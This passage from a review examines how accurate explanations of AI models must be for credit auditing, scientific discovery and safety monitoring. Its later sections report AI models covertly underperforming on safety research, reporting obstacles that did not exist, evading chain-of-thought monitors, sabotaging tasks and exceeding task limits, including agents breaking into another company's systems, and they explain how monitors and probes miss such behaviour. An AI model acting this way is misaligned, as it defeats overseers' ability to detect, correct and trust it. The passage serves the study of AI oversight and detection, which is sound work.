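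Looking inside may provide stronger evidence. Their example is a language model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Suppose an auditor trains a classifier on the model's internal activity and it cannot tell whether the user is conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues think this would be better evidence than a pile of neutral answers. It would depend on how good the classifier was, though, since a weak one could miss information that the model uses. Success would not prove flattery either, because a model can register a user's politics without acting on them. (Audits of language models for hidden goals face similar difficulties.)

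*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to testing from outside. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and says that such access carries less risk than stronger access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last point holds only if the auditor tests the same model that the bank uses on its customers. The paper's view that black-box access is necessary is compatible with the other paper's view that it is insufficient.

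Companies object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the company's servers without copying the model, or having them work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Their case for deeper access draws on many studies of individual techniques, but it lacks the most direct evidence, which would be a comparison of how many faults auditors found in the same system with different levels of access.

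### When the auditor can ignore the explanation

Bordt and colleagues think an auditor who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test for discrimination herself, on data she chooses. This is good advice for many questions. To find out whether the district matters, she can submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the district and compare the decisions, and no explanation would add much to that comparison.

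Some direct tests need facts that nobody has. One standard of fairness, equal opportunity, requires the bank to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. But as Stumpf and colleagues note, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An explanation of the model would not supply that fact either, so this limits auditing in general.

The advice is less convincing for rare faults, where the auditor's main problem is knowing what to test. An explanation can give her a lead, perhaps even if it comes from the bank. The bank has no reason to invent evidence against itself, so an explanation that names the district is worth following up, though leaving the district out proves very little.

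Sometimes an auditor has to audit the explanations themselves. American lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons, and an auditor has to examine the letters to find out whether the reasons are accurate. Bordt and colleagues accept that someone with query access can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, which is the purpose of this kind of audit.

### What supervisors and standards bodies ask for

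Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) draw a milder conclusion from the same problem in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives their own views rather than the bank's. They cite Bordt and colleagues on the lack of any ground truth for explanations, but still want financial supervisors to keep using explanation methods. They suggest requiring several at once because one may not be informative enough. Whether this helps depends on who picks the methods. A bank that assembles its own set has more room to choose than one that must report every result from a set picked by the supervisor.

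One proposal is to require more explainability for more critical uses and more complex models. It sets no numerical level, and under it, what counts as acceptable depends on the context and on what the assessor needs. National rules differ widely on what to do when a bank buys a model it doesn't fully understand. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats such a model as unfit for use, while Japan's regulator accepts that banks may have to validate it with the best information available.

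Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also let banks use some models that fall short of the standard, if the shortfall is limited and the model clearly outperforms simpler ones. In return, banks would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs that stop the model in extreme conditions. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest a stricter floor on the amount. Safeguards like these reduce *C*, the loss from relying on a wrong explanation, so the explanation can be less reliable, though they don't make it more accurate. A capital floor also works even if the bank explains its model dishonestly.

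Stumpf and colleagues report criteria that researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl drew up for auditing and for model improvement. For auditing, the auditor should actually understand the system and report trusting it, and the explanations should reflect its decisions truthfully, stay similar for similar inputs and cover as many cases as possible. The list sets no minimum score for any of these. None of the criteria would reveal that a provider had picked one explanation from many, since every candidate could be faithful and stable. The trust criterion seems misplaced, because an auditor who discovers discrimination should trust the system less.

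Krutský and colleagues recommend that explanations for auditors be verifiable, meaning that an expert can compare them with what she already knows, but they set no threshold either. This comparison could help an auditor notice a strange reason for a refusal. However, a bank that wants to pass the audit will choose the explanation that best fits her expectations, so she also needs to compare it with the model.

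The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September. It covers the objectives of different groups, including auditors and regulators. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply, which does not include setting a pass mark for faithfulness. It also makes a distinction that is useful for audits, between a "closed box", which gives outsiders only its outputs, and an "opaque box", which has no readable logic of its own. A regulator can order a company to give an auditor access to a closed box, but the system may still be opaque.

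A measurable threshold for letters to refused applicants would not be hard to write. The auditor could randomly select 300 letters the bank has already sent, change the factors named in each letter to a borderline applicant's values, and run the altered applications through the bank's model. If every refusal became an approval, the auditor could use the rule of thumb for planted faults to conclude, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of all letters would fail this test. A bank could still pass by naming the least embarrassing of several sufficient reasons, so the supervisor would also have to specify in advance which reasons the bank must give first.

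## Explanations used for scientific discovery

Unlike the auditor, the economist at the bank has nobody trying to mislead her, but she wants to use an explanation of a model to learn about borrowers. Suppose the model predicts defaults well, and an accurate explanation shows that it gives a lot of weight to how often applicants have moved house. Moving may be so expensive that it pushes people into default, or people may move because they have lost their jobs, and the job loss causes the default. The model would predict equally well either way, and a more accurate explanation would only show her more precisely how it uses the number of moves.

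A researcher can propose that moving home causes people to default on loans as soon as she has enough reason to think the idea is worth testing. She needs more to establish it, namely evidence that separates the effect of moving from the effect of losing a job, such as the repayment records of people who had to move because the council demolished their building.

### Why accuracy about the model is not enough

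Oh and Jin (2026) make the general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They describe a chain,

*f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*,

in which the model *h*\* approximates the phenomenon *f*, and the explanation *g*\* approximates the model. Reliability measures the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. Faithfulness measures the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Scientists often want a claim about the structure of *f*, meaning its causes or mechanism, and Oh and Jin argue that the two links cannot supply one, however strong they are. They give three cases.

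DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but heat maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that tell a radiologist which side of the patient is which. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on the markers. The positive and negative images came from different places, which marked them differently. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers the same way they highlighted cloudy lungs, so a reader had to know something about X-rays to tell which was a sign of disease.

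Testing at other hospitals exposed that fault, but it would miss a fault that appears at every hospital. Suppose technicians everywhere position sick patients slightly differently from healthy ones. A model that detects the position would then make the same predictions as a model that detects the disease on every X-ray anyone could collect. Researchers could tell the two models apart by testing them on a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, but in this scenario no such patient turns up by chance. They would have to edit signs of disease into an image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. Either approach would rely on knowledge about patients that they did not get from the model.

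In the third case, the pair of models mentioned at the start, both models are right on every possible input, but only one works as the phenomenon does. Two computer programs can similarly calculate 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 in different ways. The first keeps a running product, going from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24. The second splits the problem into 4 times a smaller problem, splits that again, and multiplies only when it reaches the end. If a natural process worked in the first way, even a perfect description of the second program would be wrong about how the process works. A scientist who had the first program would be right only by luck, because the second would have fit her evidence equally well.

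Suppose the economist thinks the odds are 1 to 9 that moving causes default rather than merely accompanying job loss. If the bank's data would look the same in both cases, so would the model and its explanation, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Suppose she then finds a high default rate among people whose homes the council demolished. If that result has a 90% chance when moving causes default and a 10% chance when it does not, the odds rise to 1 to 1.

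The explanation still helped her. Things that cause default usually help to predict it, so the number of moves was a better candidate cause than a feature picked at random.

### How it could work and how it does work

Oh and Jin distinguish two readings of the chain. The strong reading is that it reveals how the phenomenon actually works, and the weak reading is that it reveals how the phenomenon might work, which gives scientists something to investigate. They reject the strong reading for any claim that rests only on reliability and faithfulness.

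They think that even the weak reading needs support from outside the explanation. A faithful account of the X-ray networks lists the side markers along with the cloudy lungs, but it doesn't distinguish possible signs of COVID-19 from artifacts of image collection. To count as a serious hypothesis, an item on the list has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists understand better, or be testable on the phenomenon itself. This requirement is not demanding. Any radiologist could immediately rule out the markers, and the economist can think of a test for the effect of moving house.

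A scientist might try to avoid the problem by building known causes into the model. The economist, for example, could force her model to predict job loss first, then missed payments, then default. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the real order of events if she was right about it, but it would only be repeating her own assumption. She would also not have constrained how the model gets from job loss to missed payments, so that step might not resemble what happens in a household.

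### Where Sullivan and Durán disagree

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), also holds that the crucial evidence comes from outside the model, but she is more optimistic about what scientists can do with the model. She argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

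Her first example is a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of people on a grid and had them move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own kind. The grid ended up segregated. The model showed how mild preferences alone could produce segregation, but not whether they do so in real cities. Studies in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that such preferences matter there, evidence that could not have come from examining Schelling's rules.

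Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. That suggests it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, so doctors can learn less from it about why people fall ill. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating photographs. Given five photographs of each man, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth, although the network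 also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating profiles. Since the three are about equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in what people can learn from them must come from the evidence linking them to the world.

Sullivan disagrees with Oh and Jin on two points. She thinks an opaque model can explain how something actually works once the link between the model and the phenomenon is well supported, while Oh and Jin leave open whether outside evidence can ever achieve that. She also thinks a model can show how something is possible just by predicting well, while they want further evidence.

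The second disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two sides are discussing different kinds of claims. Sullivan's example is that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, which successful predictions prove. Oh and Jin are concerned with candidate causes, such as the idea that some entry in the records reflects a cause of schizophrenia, and successful predictions don't prove that.

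In a later paper, Sullivan adds that the high-level features a model relies on matter more than the inner details of how it works. If so, an explanation for scientists has to name the right features but does not have to describe the computation correctly.

Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that scientists may believe a model's output if the method is reliable, even if nobody can see inside it. He looks for signs of reliability in the technical testing of the algorithm, its fit with accepted science, and whether its results survive debate among specialists.

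Durán does not think accuracy alone gives a model's outputs scientific value. He discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán denies that its outputs have scientific value, because neither the network nor Wu and Zhang's interpretation of the results had any connection to accepted knowledge about crime.

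Oh and Jin accept a model's reliability as a reason to believe its predictions. A biologist can believe a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold, for example, without an explanation of how the program arrived at it. Oh and Jin object only when someone uses that reliability to support a claim about mechanism.

Part of this dispute comes from two different meanings of "reliability". Oh and Jin measure reliability only by how well predictions match outcomes, so two models with identical predictions are equally reliable. Durán also counts agreement with accepted theory, so for him one of the two could be more reliable. Oh and Jin would call that theory outside evidence. Either way, the scientist has to get the theory from a source other than a better explanation of the model.

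### A relation between knots, found and then proved

Mathematics has an unusually strict way to check a hypothesis, so it is a good field for studying how little an explanation has to get right to be useful. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) studied knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Some measurements of a knot come from geometry and others from algebra, and few results connected the two. The researchers suspected that the geometry might determine an algebraic number called the signature, *σ*.

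They trained a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements, using a large collection of knots. It was right for 78% of the knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25%. They then scored each measurement by how sensitive the network's error was to it:

*r*ᵢ = average of |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ| over the dataset,

where *L* is the error and *x*ᵢ is the measurement. Three measurements stood out. A new network that received only those three did about as well as the first, which was good evidence that the scores had identified enough of the right inputs.

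The mathematicians combined the three into a single quantity, the slope, and found that the signature was roughly half of it. A straight line based on the slope alone also predicted the signature 78% of the time. They conjectured that

|2*σ* − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂,

for some constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, where the volume is another geometric measurement. Several large datasets supported this, and it was false. The researchers built almost 36,000 knots of a special kind to look for exceptions and found some. They revised the formula to include one of the next most important measurements on the network's list, the injectivity radius:

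|2*σ* − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / (injectivity radius)³.

This one they proved.

The explanation had to put a few useful measurements near the top of a list, but it did not have to reveal the formula. An irrelevant measurement on the list would have wasted some of the mathematicians' time, but it could not have led them to prove a false theorem. They needed a proof because a model with good predictions, a sound explanation and a formula that fitted the data had still led them to a false conjecture about knots.

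In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) thinks the neural network was hardly necessary, because ordinary statistics would probably have found three relevant measurements among twelve. He did not try it, but his claim is plausible because there are only 220 ways to choose three measurements from twelve, and a patient researcher could have tested them all. His objection is about how much credit deep learning deserves and does not affect the proof.

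He is more impressed by the second result of Davies and colleagues, in the mathematics of symmetry. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, one can calculate certain formulas from networks of points and links, some with more than 360,000 points. The attributions highlighted one type of link far more often than chance would predict, although the program had no labels for the types. This surprised the mathematicians and led them to a way of dividing each network into two parts from which they could prove that the formula follows. They also conjectured that a family of such divisions would work. By 2021 they had checked this on about three million cases but had not proved it, and the experience with knots is a reason for some caution.

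### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people could learn from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the program's internal activity and searched for it by comparing sequences of moves. For each position, they took the sequence that AlphaZero rated best and one that it rated lower, and looked for the simplest *v* satisfying

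*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the internal activations along the better and the worse sequence. Such a direction marks something that is more present when AlphaZero follows its preferred plan. The researchers also reversed the inequality, to find things that a good plan avoids.

The researchers kept only AlphaZero concepts that passed two tests. First, another AI program that had not learned the concept had to get better at positions involving it after training on examples. Second, the concept had to contain something present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. In one example, most players would press their attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulls the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board.

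Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. The results suggest that they found AlphaZero's moves more often on the second attempt. That is encouraging, but the study only compared four people before and after the lesson, so practice or luck may explain some of the improvement.

For this purpose, the explanation had to pick out positions that shared something a player could learn. Nobody had to describe the shared idea correctly, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to put into words without oversimplifying. The study therefore gives little support to any verbal account of what AlphaZero was doing. Tests on an AI pupil and grandmasters checked whether the ideas could be taught, and AlphaZero's game results are the reason to think the ideas are good chess. The claim that they are new to humans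 is weaker, because it rests on comparing AlphaZero's internal activity for its own games with its activity for grandmasters' games. An idea missing from the sampled grandmasters' games could still be familiar to some players.

### A drug for COVID-19

A biological hypothesis has to be tested in the laboratory, and usually in patients as well. Durán describes how Richardson and colleagues used software from the company BenevolentAI in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The software combined research papers and medical databases into a knowledge graph, a map of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The researchers picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

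The graph also supplied reasons for considering baricitinib. The drug inhibits AAK1, a protein that helps the virus enter cells, and binds to another called GAK. It also inhibits JAK1 and JAK2, which carry signals involved in inflammation. Three other candidates inhibit only AAK1.

Because the reasons were specific, other scientists could dispute them. Favalli and colleagues pointed out that blocking JAK1 and JAK2 also weakens interferon, one of the body's main defences against viruses, and could put patients at risk of infections such as shingles. Richardson agreed that people with weak immune systems should not take the drug. Further laboratory work supported using it in hospital patients, and large clinical trials later found that it reduced deaths among them.

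The explanation had to identify a drug worth testing and give reasons that specialists could examine. Researchers then checked the proposal through laboratory work and trials. But fewer deaths in a trial do not show whether the drug worked by keeping the virus out of cells or by calming inflammation. Researchers would need experiments that separate the two effects to establish that.

All these cases are successes that became well known. They show that explanations can lead to discoveries, but not how many leads scientists follow without success.

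### How good a lead has to be

A scientist can tolerate many wrong leads if each one is quick to test. If a reliable laboratory test takes two weeks and a confirmed hypothesis saves two years of searching, then under the earlier rule for leads she should follow them when more than about 2% are right.

*From Prediction to Generation* (2026), a review of research on the sugar chains attached to proteins, describes a case that fits this pattern, in which researchers used SHAP to pick out genes that may control how the chains branch. The list included scarce genes that standard analyses tend to discard, because testing thousands of genes at once requires a very strict threshold to avoid false positives.

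Such a list can be useful even if most of it is wrong, because testing fewer genes allows a less strict threshold. Suppose a researcher wants to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. If she tests 20,000 genes, a simple correction requires each to reach a *p*-value of 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. If she tests only 20 genes picked out using SHAP, the threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which is a thousand times higher. She must test them on new samples, since she used the old ones to choose the genes. If 18 of the 20 are wrong, she has still found two that the standard analysis might have missed.

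Reviews in other fields also distinguish leads from findings. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* (2026) treats attributions as hypotheses about why a chemical is poisonous, and calls for laboratory experiments or other independent biological evidence before claiming a mechanism. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* (2026), on predicting cancer patients' response to treatment from scans, calls for further evidence even when a heat map highlights a plausible part of the tumour. It recommends comparing what the model has learned with tissue samples or gene activity, ideally in a separate group of patients. It accepts, however, that a model can be useful in the clinic without a full account of the mechanism if it is safe and predicts well elsewhere.

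To claim that one of the 20 genes controls branching, the researcher would have to switch it off in living cells and see whether the chains change. A more faithful explanation of the model might have given her a list with five real genes instead of two, but she would still have to test each of them this way.

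## Safety uses that can work with approximate explanations

A company that lets AI agents write code and run commands on its computers needs to know when one of them does something harmful. Nobody can read every log, so companies use explanations to choose which runs to check. A second model, called a monitor, flags suspicious runs based on each agent's chain of thought, or a small program flags them based on the agent's internal activity. A person or a more expensive program then checks what the agent did in those runs. Auditors who search a model for a hidden goal can likewise test a suspicion by trying to provoke the behaviour.

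These alarms are leads, like the biologist's list of genes, so most of them can be false if checking them takes little effort. Misses are more serious here, and how serious depends on whether they are random. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the runs in which an agent sabotages its task, and an agent must sabotage five runs to cause real damage. If the misses are random, the chance that it goes undetected all five times is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If instead the monitor catches everything except one kind of sabotage, which makes up a tenth of the test cases, an agent that uses only that kind will go undetected every time, even though the monitor still scores 90%.

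### What chains of thought leave out

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by planting a clue. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues did roughly this. They compared similar questions that differed in one biasing detail, which changed the answers but did not appear in the reasoning.

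Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. They concluded that reading chains of thought is a promising way to notice bad behaviour but not enough to rule it out.

Omissions like these are a serious problem for anyone who takes the text as a full account of why the model answered as it did, as many researchers seem to do. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 of them also treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 out of 42 did so.

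*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test is too strict. It argues that an explanation can leave out a hint without being false, and that the test assumes a network's computation can be turned neatly into a step-by-step story. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but a doctor who needed to know about the hint still wouldn't have been told.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked whether a model's written reasoning is still good enough to serve as an alarm. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) notes that the hints in Anthropic's tests were very easy. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason for it to appear in the reasoning. Planning a sabotage is more complicated, and a model would probably need to write some of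 it out.

METR therefore made the clues harder. It gave models maths questions that they had got wrong in all ten attempts, along with one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues were trivial, but others took work, such as an email exchange in which the reader had to solve a brainteaser and then add 4. A correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue.

METR judged the reasoning by two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed it even when the clue was complicated. The relaxed standard required the model either to acknowledge the clue or to show every major step of working it out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

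An explanation can fail a strict standard of faithfulness and still be accurate enough for a safety use, as one of METR's illustrations shows. The model is given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" and claims that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2. It later adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false account of where the arithmetic came from, but any reader can see that the arithmetic has nothing to do with the question.

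METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether a model had used a clue, based on the question, the reasoning and the answer. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without one. It did about as well on trivial clues, perhaps because a right answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without proper working.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's researchers measured whether models admit to using easy hints, while METR measured whether a reader can detect that a model used a clue, which is more relevant to an alarm. But clue use is a stand-in for harmful reasoning, and METR needed a somewhat unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may also have made them mention the clues more. METR also tried to get models to hide their reasoning, and describes its results as robust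 to modest amounts of such pressure. These tests are getting harder to run. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 uses planted clues far less than earlier models did, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

### Measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness

Monitorability is the extent to which someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what they need to know about its behaviour. Faithfulness is whether the text correctly describes the computation. The story about the dream is unfaithful but easy to monitor. A chain of thought could also be accurate in what it includes but hard to monitor, if it is too short or garbled to follow.

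Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a set of tests for monitorability in December 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of them, describes three types. In each, a separate monitor reads the chain of thought, without the final answer, and has to work something out:

- In an intervention test, researchers add an influence such as a hint, confirm that it changes the model's behaviour, and ask whether the monitor can detect its influence.
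- In a process test, the monitor looks for the steps that the task requires, such as the theorems needed to solve a physics problem.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the final answer, for instance whether it contains a deliberate mistake.

A common score is the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of real cases the monitor catches) and specificity (the share of innocent cases it clears):

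g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity).

Some researchers report the product of sensitivity and specificity, which is the square of their geometric mean. For o3 in METR's experiment, the product would be 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0, and one that flags runs by tossing a coin scores 0.25. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses this product and leaves out tests in which the hint changes the model's output less than 5% of the time, since there would be hardly any influence to detect.

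*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a less demanding measure. A language model grades existing chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A developer could use these grades to check whether a change in training has made the reasoning harder to read. Emmons and colleagues don't intend the measure to replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

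Both measures fit the alarm better than faithfulness does, because they test what the monitor has to do. But both are usually averages over many cases, so they don't show whether the misses are random. The scores also depend on the monitor, so a more capable one can raise them without any change in the reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra both under ordinary conditions and while encouraging it to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra's monitorability score was lower at most output lengths, so the decrease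 is probably not just because Astra writes less.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, on reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI had previously treated low scores as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but on much longer chains, so that figure is not directly comparable.

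High controllability doesn't prove that a model will evade monitors. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitor evasion across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's experiments, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection.

The direct evidence on chain-of-thought monitoring is more worrying. When OpenAI told Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less reasoning, and some successful simulated attacks contained only commands. Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitor detecting it, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI had asked it to attempt. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to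 tasks that need little reasoning.

That fits METR's finding and also shows why the finding may not last. Suppose an act of sabotage takes ten steps of thought. A model that can do only three steps between one written word and the next has to write something down, but a model that can do ten does not. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline in readable reasoning since GPT-5 to design, training methods and the wish to save computing costs, as well as to greater ability. Astra reportedly uses a design called a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found several safety experts less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody can read the reasoning.

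The decrease also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 runs and the monitor caught 80 of them. Astra's 40 flags could then mean 50 bad runs with the monitor still catching 80%, or 100 bad runs with the monitor catching only 40%. To the extent that the flags depended on the chain of thought, nobody can tell these cases apart without a separate estimate of how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's earlier *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that new training cut covert actions by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but it also warns that its results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

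A monitor's misses are not always random. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist when they gave it safety research to do. They then built a coding test with matched tasks, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra completed about 10% of the required items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it did not. In most of the sessions that first raised the suspicion, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors raised no alarm. One OpenAI researcher suggested that Astra found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly, and saw no evidence of a strategy. The misses were concentrated in safety research, so an average over all tasks would barely show them.

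Chains of thought are still useful as leads. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them.

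So a monitor can tolerate omissions in a model's written reasoning only while harmful tasks require the model to reason in writing and the model doesn't adapt what it writes to the monitor. A company can test both conditions by planting misbehaviour that takes little thought, and by comparing runs where the model knows about the monitor with runs where it doesn't. It should also have the monitor look at actions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which discusses the system card of Astra's successor, reports that the newer model is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

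### Probes on internal activity

Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations as an alternative. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If **x** is the list of activations at some layer, the probe calculates

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* by training the probe on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A probe costs almost nothing to run, and it can work even if the model writes no reasoning.

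Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such probes on a version of Llama 3.3 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained the probes on simple examples, including role-play, and tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers considered this promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

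The probe can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a company handles a million chats a day, of which 100 are deceptive. At those rates, the probe would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. By the earlier rule for leads, checking every alarm is worthwhile if catching one deceptive chat is worth more than the cost of about 106 checks. A larger model could do each check for a few pence.

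The probe can be a good alarm even if nobody knows what it detects. It could respond to something that merely accompanies deception, such as extra effort in composing the answer. An explanation of how the model deceives would have to meet a much higher standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

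Whatever the probe detects may be missing in the cases that matter, because researchers can only train a probe on deception they know how to produce. A probe trained on role-play may have learned to recognise a model playing a liar, and could miss one that leaves a fact out of a report. The 1% to 5% miss rate in the experiment would not measure that risk. If the company trains the model until the alarms stop, it may also end up with a model whose deception the probe can't detect.

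Combining two alarms catches more bad runs only if they miss different ones. Suppose a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor each miss 5% of bad runs. Together they will miss only 0.25% if their misses are independent, but 5% if they miss the same runs. A company can estimate how much the misses overlap by planting faults and counting how many get past both, but the count will only cover the kinds of fault it planted.

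### Audits for hidden goals

In an audit for hidden goals, investigators look for an aim that a model acquired in training and doesn't reveal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic staged such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model an unwanted aim and trained the model not to reveal it. The aim was to do whatever the model believed would score well with reward models, the programs that score answers during training, including by exploiting their errors. One invented error was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it made no sense.

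Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find the aim.

An approximate explanation was enough for the winning teams. A badly labelled feature that suggested an interest in reward models would have been a good lead, because the team could then search the training data for matching documents or ask the model for a recipe. Orgad and colleagues also list Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude among the few interpretability results that are both concrete and well tested.

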